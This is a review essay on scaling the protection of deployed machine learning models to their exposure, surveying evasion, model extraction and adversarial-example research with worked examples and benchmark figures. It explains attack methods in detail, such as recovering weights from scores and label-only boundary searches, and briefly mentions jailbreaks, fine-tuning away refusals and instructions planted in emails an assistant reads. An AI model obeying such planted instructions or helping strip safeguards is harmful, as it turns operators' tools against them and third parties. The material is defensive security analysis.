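# Matching the protection of a deployed machine learning model to its exposure

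## What exposure is and which attacks it makes possible

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's answers on the examples are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Deployment begins when the model starts to handle real inputs, such as when an email provider turns on a spam filter, a bank scores card payments, or a company opens a chatbot to the public. Deployment also puts the model within reach of people its operator does not control. Exposure is the extent of that reach, including who can use the model, how often, what it returns, and what outsiders know about it.

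People who can reach a model can use it against its operator or others. Evasion means crafting an input so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted answer. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until the filter lets it through. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, stresses that the input need not be a subtly altered version of a normal one, and that an attacker who finds one input the model gets wrong can send it repeatedly.

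Extraction means using a model's answers to copy the model or to recover its training data. A rival of a property website could submit thousands of invented houses, record the price estimates and train its own estimator on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and with the owner's permission it is an ordinary way to build a smaller model. Recovering training data can also harm the people the data describes. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a review of such attacks, gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. An attacker who establishes that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was infected.

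Misuse is the use of a working model for a harmful purpose that its operator forbids, such as asking a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. Operators guard against it with refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It is technically a kind of evasion, but the harm falls on third parties, which is one reason the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) puts attacks that enable misuse in a separate category in its taxonomy.

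An attacker's methods depend on what the attacker can see. White-box access is access to the model's internals, including its weights, and it lets an attacker calculate directly how each small change to an input would shift the answer. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's answers, one query at a time, where a query is an input and the answer it returns. The attacker can probe the target and adjust the inputs based on its answers, or build a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the target, and use it to prepare attacks that may also work on the target. NIST also recognises grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Goodfellow rightly complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, points out that even an attacker supposedly without any knowledge has some idea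 of the task and of the data behind the model.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing generative models, which produce text or images, on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. A similar scale works for all kinds of models if it includes an extra level for models on users' devices.

Exposure is lowest when a model is used internally and only the operator's staff can query it. An attacker then has to be an employee, break into the network, or find a way to plant inputs. This still leaves some risk. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web application security, says an insider may be much more likely to attack than an anonymous outsider.

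When verified partners get access, people outside the organisation can for the first time choose inputs and study the model's answers. This is enough for them to practise evasion attacks or collect answers for building a copy of the model. The operator knows who each partner is but, as Solaiman notes, cannot fully monitor whether partners share their screens or passwords.

When anyone can register to use an interface without approval, strangers can try to misuse the model, and a single attacker can hold several accounts. The operator still has considerable control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for regulating access to advanced AI, describes structured access, in which developers provide capabilities only through a controlled interface so that they can enforce their policies, monitor use and revoke access.

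An anonymous public service also has no user accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observes that attackers often query a model repeatedly, much faster than a typical user would, and its *Machine learning principles* therefore recommend looking for unusual behaviour. When there are no accounts, an attacker can spread the queries out, and the operator has little information to link them and no specific user to ban.

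Shipping a model on users' devices lets an attacker test it privately and without limit, and usually read its weights too. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes an attack on the phishing detector built into Google's Chrome browser. Researchers worked out the detector's algorithm, its parameters, and the web page features that counted most. The same attack would have been more difficult against a model on a remote server. Encryption can remove part of the attacker's advantage. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes a model kept in a sealed region of the device's processor, where the device's holder can query it without limit but cannot read it.

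When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so attackers no longer need to extract them from an app or copy the model through its answers. Open weights also make the model easy to alter, which NIST calls model control. This includes training the model further to remove its refusals. Anyone who does this can share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves.

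The operator's remaining control falls less evenly than the attacker's opportunities rise.

| Level | Monitor use | Patch the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verified partners | Yes, by named user | Yes | Yes, partner by partner |
| Open registration | Yes, by account | Yes | Yes, account by account |
| Anonymous public service | Yes, but queries have no name attached | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once |
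| On users' devices | Only what the device reports back | Only where the device installs the update | Only in part |
| Open weights | No, when users run it themselves | No; old copies keep working | No |

An operator can quickly change a model for every user while it stays on the operator's servers, but not once copies leave, whether or not the operator meant to release them. Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

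### The parts of exposure

The ladder is convenient, but it packs several different quantities into one. Salem and colleagues offer a neat way to see two of them. They write black-box access as an oracle, a procedure that takes an input *x*, adds one to a counter *q*, and then follows a rule:

if *q* ≤ *N*, return arg max θ(*x*); otherwise return nothing.

Here θ(*x*) is the model's list of confidences, one for each possible answer, "arg max" picks the answer with the highest confidence, and *N* is the query volume, the number of queries the operator allows. Replacing "arg max θ(*x*)" with θ(*x*) changes the detail of the output from label-only (just the decision) to scores (the decision with the model's confidence). One public service may allow fifty label-only queries, while another returns every score and sets no query limit.

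How an attack works depends on how much detail the model's output gives. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker who alters an image and sees the score for the right answer fall from 98% to 95% knows that the change helped, even though the decision is the same. If the model returns only labels, the attacker sees no change until the decision flips. Suya and colleagues explain that attacks on label-only models therefore usually start with an input that already gets the wrong answer the attacker wants, then make it more like the original step by step. Query limits make this search slower and more expensive, but they do little to prevent reuse, since an input that works needs only one query the next time.

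Exposure also includes what the public knows about the model's design, which an attacker can learn without sending any queries. NCSC warns that a company that announces which open model it built on also tells attackers where to find a surrogate derived from the same model.

Exposure also depends on how many users a model has and who they are. An operator may give ten auditors far deeper access than it gives ten million customers, because some research is impossible without the weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Beyond Release* that availability and access are different things. By their estimate from early 2025, a buyer needed at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors to run Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B at reduced numerical precision. GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI did not release, cost $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input.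 GPT-4 was therefore in some respects the more exposed of the two, because more people could practically use it. Renting computers narrows the gap, and a small open-weight model may run on a laptop, so open-weight models also differ in how many people can use them.

Reversibility is the last part of exposure, and even that does not track the ladder perfectly. Some operators let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) through the ordinary interface. NIST counts this as model control, the same capability that open weights give, though here the operator can still switch the service off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and argues that the risks depend on which combination of components a developer makes public. The risks also depend on the combination for models that nobody would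 think of as "released". Because "private" and "public" each describe a bundle of properties, an operator has to examine those properties individually to choose protections.

### Indirect exposure

A spam filter does not fit neatly into any of the six levels. Outsiders have no interface for submitting a trial message and seeing the verdict, but spammers choose what they send to it. A model has indirect exposure when outsiders cannot query it but can shape its inputs. Suya and colleagues treat this as a separate category in their taxonomy of black-box attacks, with a malware detector as the example. They rate it the most challenging setting for the attacker, who gets no feedback to learn from.

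An attacker can still attack such a model through surrogates. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues that used five image classifiers. The experimenters crafted images to fool four of the classifiers and then tested the images on the fifth, leaving out each classifier in turn. The left-out classifier got between 0% and 6% of the images right, even though the attacker had sent it no queries. Any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong answer.

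The filter may not be well isolated anyway. A spammer can open a mailbox with the same provider, send messages to that mailbox and see which folder they land in, which amounts to label-only access.

With language models, this problem now affects many systems besides filters. A company may restrict an assistant to its own staff but let it read incoming email or web pages. NIST lists control over such material as an attacker capability, because a document can contain instructions that the model then follows. Listing this assistant as "internal use" in an inventory therefore understates its exposure, even though only staff use it.

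### Likelihood and severity

All of this concerns likelihood, the probability that an attack succeeds. Salem and colleagues observe that severity, the harm a successful attack would do, depends more on the attacker's goal and the design of the system, such as how sensitive its training data are, than on the kind of access. The infected patient in their example is harmed just as much if the attacker had only black-box access.

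OWASP's method for rating risks scores likelihood and impact separately, then multiplies them. For likelihood, an assessor scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and takes the average. One factor is the size of the group that could attack, from 2 for developers to 9 for anonymous internet users. Moving a system from one extreme to the other raises the average by 7/8 of a point, while the low, medium and high bands are each three points wide. Exposure also affects other factors, such as the access an attack requires and whether anyone reviews the logs, so its full effect can be larger. The scores are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and OWASP refers readers to more mature methods.

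Suppose a streaming site lets anonymous visitors query a film recommender, and a hospital runs a model that suggests drug doses to its own doctors. Thousands of people could tamper with the recommender, but the usual result would be a bad film suggestion. A wrong answer from the dosing model could kill a patient, though hardly anyone can reach it. OWASP's grid rates both risks as medium, since the first combines high likelihood with low impact and the second low likelihood with high impact. They tie exactly partly because the grid has only three levels for each factor, but a rule based only on exposure would have put nearly all the protection on the recommender. However, if the recommender's developer trained it on identifiable viewing histories, extraction would be much more serious than evasion.

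The separation is imperfect because reversibility affects severity as well as likelihood. Harm from a model that nobody can recall may go on for years.

Defences against evasion often make a model less accurate on honest inputs, which is a reason to limit their use. Suppose a defence loses *c* points of accuracy on honest inputs and gains *g* points on adversarial ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth using only when the adversarial share of inputs exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). Goodfellow put this threshold at about 7.1% for one defended image classifier. If a successful attack does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *kg*). With *k* at 100, the threshold for the same classifier falls below one adversarial input in a thousand. Knowing a model's exposure can help estimate the adversarial share of inputs, but not how harmful a successful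 attack would be, so *k* has to be estimated separately.

Under proportionality, an operator should protect a model more strongly the more exposed it is, and may protect it less where few people can reach or influence it. The more severe a successful attack would be, the lower the likelihood of one the operator can accept after adding protections. NCSC suggests a cautious version of proportionality, saying that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed one. Tiered access applies the idea within a single service by giving users different capabilities or outputs according to how far the operator has verified them. An operator can usually establish a model's exposure from its design and logs, but has to estimate the chance of a successful attack. The evidence therefore has to show whether exposure predicts risk well enough for operators to allocate protection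 by it.

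## Theory: what an attacker can learn from queries alone

Theory gives the cleanest evidence on how exposure affects attacks, if not the most realistic, because a theorist can hold everything about a model fixed except what outsiders may send it and what they get back. Theorists treat the model as an oracle, as Salem and colleagues do when they cap an attacker at *N* queries, and work out how many queries an attacker needs to evade or copy it. How fast this number, called the attack's query complexity, grows usually matters more than its value for any one model. Attacks on small models tend to be practical if the growth is polynomial (no faster than some fixed power of the model's size), but a few dozen extra features can make an attack infeasible if the growth is exponential.

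### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer can learn about a filter from a test mailbox. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message *x*ᵃ, the best sales pitch. Any departure from the ideal has a cost:

*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*, such as whether a certain word appears, and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing it. Removing the product's name has a higher cost than removing most other words. The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that passes the filter and doesn't care how the rest of the filter works.

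A linear filter gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose first that features can take any value. The spammer changes the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the one that passed. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight. The spammer repeatedly halves that last change to bring the message almost exactly to the threshold, then steps a fixed distance away and changes each other feature in turn until the verdict flips again. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight. The spammer then goes back to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Because each search works by halving, doubling its precision takes only one more query, and the total number of queries stays polynomial.

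Features that are either present or absent are harder, because a word can't be partly included. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know this to get past the filter. Starting from a message that passes, the spammer can keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as many changes as the best one. A proof that the filter is hard to learn exactly should therefore not reassure an operator worried about evasion, which is still easy.

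They also tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In about 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack never found the pair of near-identical messages it needs to start. In the remaining runs, more than half of the disguised messages used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the attacker tried. Even 9,000 test emails to one mailbox would be conspicuous, though the spammer has to find the wording only once.

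*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a wider family of classifiers, in which either the blocked or the accepted inputs form a region without dents or holes. An attacker can also evade these with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using polynomially many queries and without first working out where the filter's boundary lies.

### Solving for the weights

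When a service returns only labels, extraction is generally harder than evasion because the attacker wants the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that much of this difficulty disappears when the service also returns its confidence.

Their simplest target is logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions. It multiplies the *d* features of an input *x* by weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

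*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Rearranging gives

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The attacker chose *x* and can calculate the left-hand side from the score, so the only unknowns are *w* and *b*, which contain *d* + 1 numbers in total. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The attacker therefore needs at least *d* + 1 queries to recover the model, and *d* + 1 are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. The attacker can prepare the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the owner used to train the model.

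Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications on 20 features (the numbers are illustrative). An application with every feature at zero returns a score of 0.27. Since log(0.27/0.73) is about −1, *b* is about −1. A second application with only the first feature set to 1 returns 0.5, and log(0.5/0.5) is 0, so the first weight is about 1. Nineteen more queries give the other weights, bringing the total to 21 queries.

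If the lender returns only "approve" or "decline", the attacker can take one application of each kind, test the point halfway between them, and keep halving the remaining gap. After about 20 halvings, the gap is roughly a millionth of its original width, so the attacker has a point practically on the boundary between approval and refusal. In a space of 20 features, 20 independent boundary points determine the boundary, so the attack takes about 400 queries, plus a few to find starting applications.

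The attacker still can't recover the model's confidences. Doubling every weight and the constant turns a total of 1 into 2, which raises the score from 73% to 88%, but every decision stays the same. An attacker who sees only labels therefore can't tell the doubled model from the original.

Suppose the lender also limits each account to 100 queries a day.

| Output | Queries needed | One account | Ten accounts |
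|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 21 | First day | First day |
| Labels only | About 400 | Fourth day | First day |

Hiding the scores makes the attack about 19 times as long and keeps the confidences secret. The rate limit does not slow the attack while the scores are visible. Once they are hidden, it delays an attacker with one account until the fourth day but does not delay an attacker with ten. If the scores were visible, the lender would have to allow only two queries a day to delay an attacker with ten accounts until the second day, which would make the service nearly useless. Hiding the scores also makes the model less useful to customers who need the confidences to rank applicants or set a different cut-off.

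The gap that Tramèr and colleagues measured was larger than in this example. Their averages were:

| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, exact copy | 2,050 queries, near-exact boundary |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, exact copy | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, about 99% agreement |

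An attacker who settled for a two-class copy that agreed with the original on 99% of test inputs needed only 827 labels.

The researchers also ran the attack on two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they used 1,485 queries to copy a model that predicts income. The attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. On BigML, they copied a decision tree, a model that asks a series of questions and ends at one of many leaves. Trees have no equation to solve, but different leaves tend to have different confidence scores, so an attacker can use the score to identify the leaf. That attack took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The services have changed since 2016, but the algebra still applies to any logistic regression that returns precise scores.

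Rounding the scores is a compromise between showing and hiding them. For logistic regression with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Rounding protected most of the decision trees much better, because leaves with similar scores became indistinguishable. An operator therefore needs to know the kind of model to judge how much protection less detailed answers provide.

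A copy also helps with later attacks, because it gives the attacker something close to white-box access to the original model. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face recogniser trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face from such a model, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all the faces from the copy without sending any more. A query limit based on the number needed to reconstruct all the faces directly would have been about twenty times too high.

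### Neural networks as ciphers

In larger neural networks, data pass through several layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple non-linear function to it, so the output can't be rearranged into a linear equation. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used methods from codebreaking instead. They compared the weights to a secret key, and an attacker who picks inputs and reads outputs to a codebreaker carrying out a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and since neural networks aren't designed to withstand them, the three researchers would find it "deeply surprising" if networks did.

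Their attack applies to networks whose units use the ReLU function, which outputs a unit's weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is linear within each region of inputs, and its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. The attacker can work out the weights leading into that unit from how sharply the slope changes in different directions. The attacker collects enough of these switching points to work out the first layer, removes its effect, and repeats the process on the second.

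The attack took 2^21.5 queries, or about 3 million, for a network of 100,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. It ran in under an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 3 × 10^-8. At 100 queries a day per account, sending that many queries would take 81 years from one account, or a month from a thousand. So a rate limit that hardly slows someone copying the lender's model is a serious obstacle to copying even a modest-sized network.

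Setting the limit just under the published figure would be a mistake, though. For logistic regression with exact scores, *d* + 1 is a true minimum, but the figures for neural networks describe only the best attack so far. On one tiny network, Carlini and colleagues needed 2^16 queries, while an earlier attack had used 2^22, 64 times as many.

Hiding the scores still looked like a strong defence. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the researchers behind four earlier attacks had all described label-only output as a defence against exact copying. The paper presented an attack that needs only labels, but one step took exponential time. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed an attack that runs in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction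 Really Polynomial?* (2025) objected that this claim assumes every unit is on for half of all inputs. Real networks contain units that are practically always on, and these can make the attack infeasible. The paper proposed a partial remedy, but called both its own attack and the one it criticised "entirely theoretical", because small numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

Less than a year later, the same three cryptographers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), overturned that verdict in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* by copying trained networks from labels alone. The networks were very small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise, not real images, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on the pictures people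 would submit. Even so, in about two years label-only output has gone from a presumed defence against exact copying to an obstacle that attackers can overcome with substantial effort, at least for small networks.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number and width of its layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, show that an attacker who sees raw outputs doesn't need this knowledge. The attacker guesses the width of a layer, starting from one unit and counting up, and a wrong guess leaves recognisable traces in the equations. In their comparisons, one version of the method used two to five times as many queries as an attack in which the architecture was known, and another used about the same number. The largest network in those tests had about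 55,000 weights and took between 8 and 14 million queries. They conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to keep a model confidential, which is probably right for networks of this kind.

These attacks do not readily apply to large production models. They rely on high-precision arithmetic, 64-bit in the 2020 work, while operators commonly run language models at 16 bits or fewer to save money. An attacker must also be able to submit any list of numbers as an input, but a chatbot accepts only text. Finally, the attacker needs raw outputs or a clean label, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random.

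The type of network also limits these attacks, though less than it once did. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2020 that ReLU was the one assumption they could not drop, but researchers have since extended the attacks to several smoother functions. Most language models are transformers, which combine a mechanism called attention with units that multiply two learned signals. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks these units, but only in isolation from the rest of the model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers attention weights in a simplified setting and disclaims any "immediate implications".

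Size is another barrier. Llama 3.1 405B has about four million times as many weights as the digit network. If copying it also took 30 queries per weight, which nobody has shown, the total would be 12 trillion queries. These barriers protect the weights but not the model's abilities. They don't prevent distillation, because it needs only ordinary questions and answers.

### What delay is worth

Cryptographers have long distrusted defences that depend on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's owners can change its key in minutes, but they cannot quickly replace the whole system, which someone will eventually capture or work out. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, operators of machine learning models should choose defences that still hold when the attacker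 knows the design of both the model and its defences.

It is hard to decide what counts as a model's key. The weights are the closest equivalent, but every answer from the model reveals a little about them, whereas an attacker can submit any number of messages to a good cipher and learn practically nothing about its key. On a strict reading, an operator should assume that attackers will eventually have the weights too, and that hiding scores or limiting queries only delays this. The results on labels and architecture support that reading for small models.

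Delaying an attacker can be worthwhile even if the attack would eventually succeed. Manufacturers rate safes, for example, by how many minutes they resist tools. A model may also change before the attacker has finished. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) observes that operators retune their models often, even daily. If the lender retuned its model daily, a single account collecting labels for four days would be mixing answers from four different models. But small adjustments might not move the boundary far enough to spoil an approximate copy, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter today is of any use tomorrow.

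Delay also costs the attacker money. An attacker who cares only about profit will give up when

*Qc* + *As* + *E* > *PG*

where *Q* is the number of queries, *c* the price of each, *A* the number of accounts, *s* the cost of opening one, *E* the cost of expertise and computing, *P* the chance of success and *G* the gain from succeeding. If the operator allows *r* queries per account per day and the attacker wants to finish within *T* days, the attacker needs at least *Q*/(*rT*) accounts. Substituting this for *A*, and ignoring the need to round up to whole accounts, gives

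*Q*(*c* + *s*/(*rT*)) + *E* > *PG*

The rate limit *r* appears only in the term *s*/(*rT*). If accounts cost nothing to open, that term is zero and the limit does not raise the attacker's cost. Identity checks raise *s*, and hiding scores raises *Q*, which multiplies everything in the brackets. These measures therefore work much better together than separately.

As an illustration, suppose an attacker pays $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the lowest price Google charged in 2016 according to Tramèr and colleagues, and $50 per account to pass an identity check. Excluding the cost of expertise, copying the lender's model from labels within a day takes four accounts and costs about $200. With visible scores, it takes one account and costs about $50. Copying the 100,000-weight network within a month takes about a thousand accounts and costs about $51,000, nearly all of it for identity checks. If accounts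 were free, copying the network would cost about $1,500.

The attacker's gain is limited, because a rational attacker won't spend more on a copy than on the cheapest honest alternative. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that copying the BigML tree saves money for anyone who wants more than 1,150 predictions. They are unsure whether copying a neural network from labels would save any money compared with paying for the service. The attack on the network that recognizes handwritten digits proves that copying is possible, but nobody would have a reason to do it, because the training images are public and anyone can train another such network on a laptop.

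The condition also covers only attackers who decide on financial grounds. Someone who wants to hurt a hospital's patients may gain no money from an attack, and *G* measures the attacker's gain, not the victims' losses, which can be very different. An operator who relies on the inequality alone will therefore underprotect the models where a successful attack would be most severe.

### What a query count leaves out

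The lender's model takes 21 queries to copy, however many competitors want to copy it. Theory can therefore rank outputs and limits by how much work they cause an attacker, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to try, which theory can't determine.

Theory also does not settle how good a copy has to be. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want a model that does the same task about as well and those who want one that reproduces the original's answers, including its mistakes. Most of the theorems concern the second goal, but many attackers would be content with the first. A rival lender, for example, wants a model that predicts defaults and has no use for the original's errors. An attacker preparing evasion may need even less. Tramèr and colleagues point to experiments by Papernot and others in which adversarial examples transferred with high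 probability from a surrogate that matched its target on only about 80% of test inputs. The number of queries needed to make such a rough copy depends on the data and the training method, so it has to be found by experiment.

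## Laboratory experiments: how access changes attacks and which defences hold

Experiments can also measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, provided that researchers keep the model the same and vary only what the attacker knows. An early case concerns SHIELD, a defence for image classifiers published in 2018. SHIELD first applies JPEG compression to each picture, which discards fine detail and may discard an attacker's changes with it. It varies the strength of the compression at random across the picture and takes the majority vote of four classifiers as its final answer. Its developers tested it against an attacker who knew the classifiers' architecture but did not know their weights or that a defence existed. This attacker lowered accuracy by 16.3%, compared with 57.2% for an undefended classifier.

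Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, then tested SHIELD against better-informed attackers. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop SHIELD, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written 16/255). The attacker had to produce the wrong answer that the classifiers had rated least likely.

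| What the attacker knows | Attacker gets the chosen answer | SHIELD is still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including all the weights | 64.3% | 1.7% |
| Architecture and defence, but no weights | 0% | 21.4% to 30.3% |
| Architecture only | 0% | 38.1% |
| No attack | – | 63.3% |

The range in the second row depends on how many stand-in classifiers the attacker used, from one to four. The team also varied how many of SHIELD's four classifiers the attacker had the weights for. The weights of one classifier were enough to cut accuracy to 20.3%, but the attacker had the least control over the answer in that case and the most with the weights of all four.

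Without the weights, the attacker could still cause errors but could no longer control which answer the model gave. Whether withholding the weights is enough protection depends on the application. A burglar who must get a face recogniser to identify them as the company's director needs that control, but one who can pass as any of 500 employees needs much less of it.

Cornelius found that cropping, separate from SHIELD's compression, had contributed significantly to the published results. The original evaluation code cropped every picture, a step normally reserved for training, and the attacks had not allowed for it. The developers had also derived all four classifiers from the same pre-trained model, which made them too alike. Training each one from scratch cut the fully informed attacker's success from 64.3% to 48.9% and raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 63.3% to 77%.

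### How evasion works at each level of access

An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient. For each colour value in a picture, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The simplest gradient attack moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

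Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the altered one, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. Tiny changes are enough because there are many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so if each change adds 0.0001 to the loss, together they add about 15. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The attacker does all of this on their own computer, so the operator sees nothing until the finished picture arrives.

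When a service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture and comparing the scores before and after. Testing every colour value separately would take about 150,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks change whole regions at once and keep the changes that help. The Square attack, one of the best known, succeeded on 99.8% of pictures with an average of 401 queries each, according to figures collected in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025). The target was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range.

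An attacker who sees only labels can use repeated halving, as the spammer does, to measure how far the picture is from the model's decision boundary in a given direction, and then look for directions in which the boundary is closer. Each measurement takes several queries, so the first attacks of this kind were very slow. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifiers, reports that the number of queries per picture fell from about a million to tens of thousands, then to a few thousand, and by 2021 to under a thousand for the two fastest methods.

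Label-only attacks are still improving. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that succeeds more often than earlier methods and needs fewer queries, with the clearest advantage when the attacker can send only a few. The paper's theoretical bound for purely random guessing grows exponentially with image size, but attackers don't need to recover the whole gradient. Earlier experiments cited in the paper achieved success rates above 70% after recovering the right direction for only the most influential 20% to 30% of values.

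An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer, which means attacking a surrogate model and hoping that the result also fools the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many such attacks on 1,000 pictures with changes of up to 16/255. They prepared the pictures on a ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended classifiers. A basic gradient attack in small steps fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but the others only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time, apparently because it exploited quirks of the surrogate. One of the newer attacks fooled the ResNet-50 slightly less often (97.5%) but the others much more often (46.3% to 84.6%). Its lowest success rate was on a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from the surrogate.

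Those figures count any wrong answer as a success, while the attacker in the SHIELD study needed a particular wrong answer, so they don't contradict that study's zero success rates. They do suggest that the zeros partly reflect the limits of the attacks available in 2019. Cornelius and colleagues predicted that attackers without the weights would do better with more transferable attacks or with queries.

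Real attackers can also combine methods. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compares 59 attacks that don't use the target's weights, found that the most effective query attacks also used a surrogate. The attacker uses the surrogate to find promising changes to an input and queries the target to check them, which takes fewer queries than searching from scratch. An operator who tests only pure query attacks will probably set the query limit too high.

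### The same model at four levels of access

Comparing figures from different papers is risky because the models, pictures and permitted changes differ. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids this by running many attacks on the same two ResNet-50 classifiers. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, meaning its training data included attacked pictures. The attacks could change a picture by at most 4/255, and they succeeded if the classifier changed its answer.

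| Attack and what it needs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (weights) | – | 43.8% |
| Square (scores) | 79.0% | 16.1% |
| SignFlip (labels) | 40% at most | 4.3% |
| LGV (surrogate, no queries) | About 90% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% |

On the ordinary classifier, an attacker who never sent a query did at least as well as one who saw every score. Hiding the scores or limiting queries would not have hindered the attacker who sent none. On the adversarially trained classifier, the attack success rate fell steadily as access decreased, from 43.8% with the weights to about 3% without any queries. Restricting access therefore protected the model well only after adversarial training. This result covers one architecture, but it is evidence against treating the two kinds of protection as substitutes.

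The low transfer rates depend on attackers using ordinary surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, success against well-defended targets rose by about six percentage points on average. One attack's success rate against a large, strongly defended model rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 points. An attacker therefore gains from knowing which kind of defence the target uses, and can download suitable surrogates because researchers publish robust models.

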